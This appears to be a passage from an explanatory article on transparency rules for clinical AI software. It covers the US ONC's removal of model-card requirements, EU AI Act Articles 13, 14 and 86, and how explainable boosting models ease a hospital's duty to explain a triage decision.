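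The government then proposed to drop the requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the office that runs the certification programme, describes a plan to "fully remove" the model cards. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That concern is reasonable because few clinicians may open the cards, but the people who choose and check a hospital's software could still need them. The office has since completed the rule, and ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* links to a table of the criteria it removed or revised. Hospitals should check that table before relying on receiving a model card, and can ask for the same facts in their contracts either way.

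### The EU AI Act

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device. If it contains AI and needs an assessment by an outside body, the AI Act of 2024 classes it as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer here is the hospital. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures.

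The phrase "sufficiently transparent" is hard to read as requiring a glass-box model, because the same article requires information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable". Lawmakers who wanted to ban black boxes would probably have left out that condition. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. It mentions interpretation tools, which could include SHAP. Regulators or courts may still take a stricter view once these duties apply.

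The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, set these new dates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation only for decisions based on systems in the Act's own list. That list includes emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services, but not medical devices in general. A patient discharged with the help of the Leiden model would therefore probably have no claim under this article. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the developers' duties, so the postponement may not apply to it in the same way.

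The right applies only if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a triage system rated a patient as low risk and a nurse sent the patient home. The hospital could say that the nurse relied on the score, list the findings the nurse considered, and explain why nobody overruled the score. It could also give the exact contribution of each finding to the score if the system used an EBM, whereas with a black-box model it would have to approximate those contributions and be ready to defend the approximation. This is a practical advantage of the EBM, but the right to an explanation does not require the hospital to use one.
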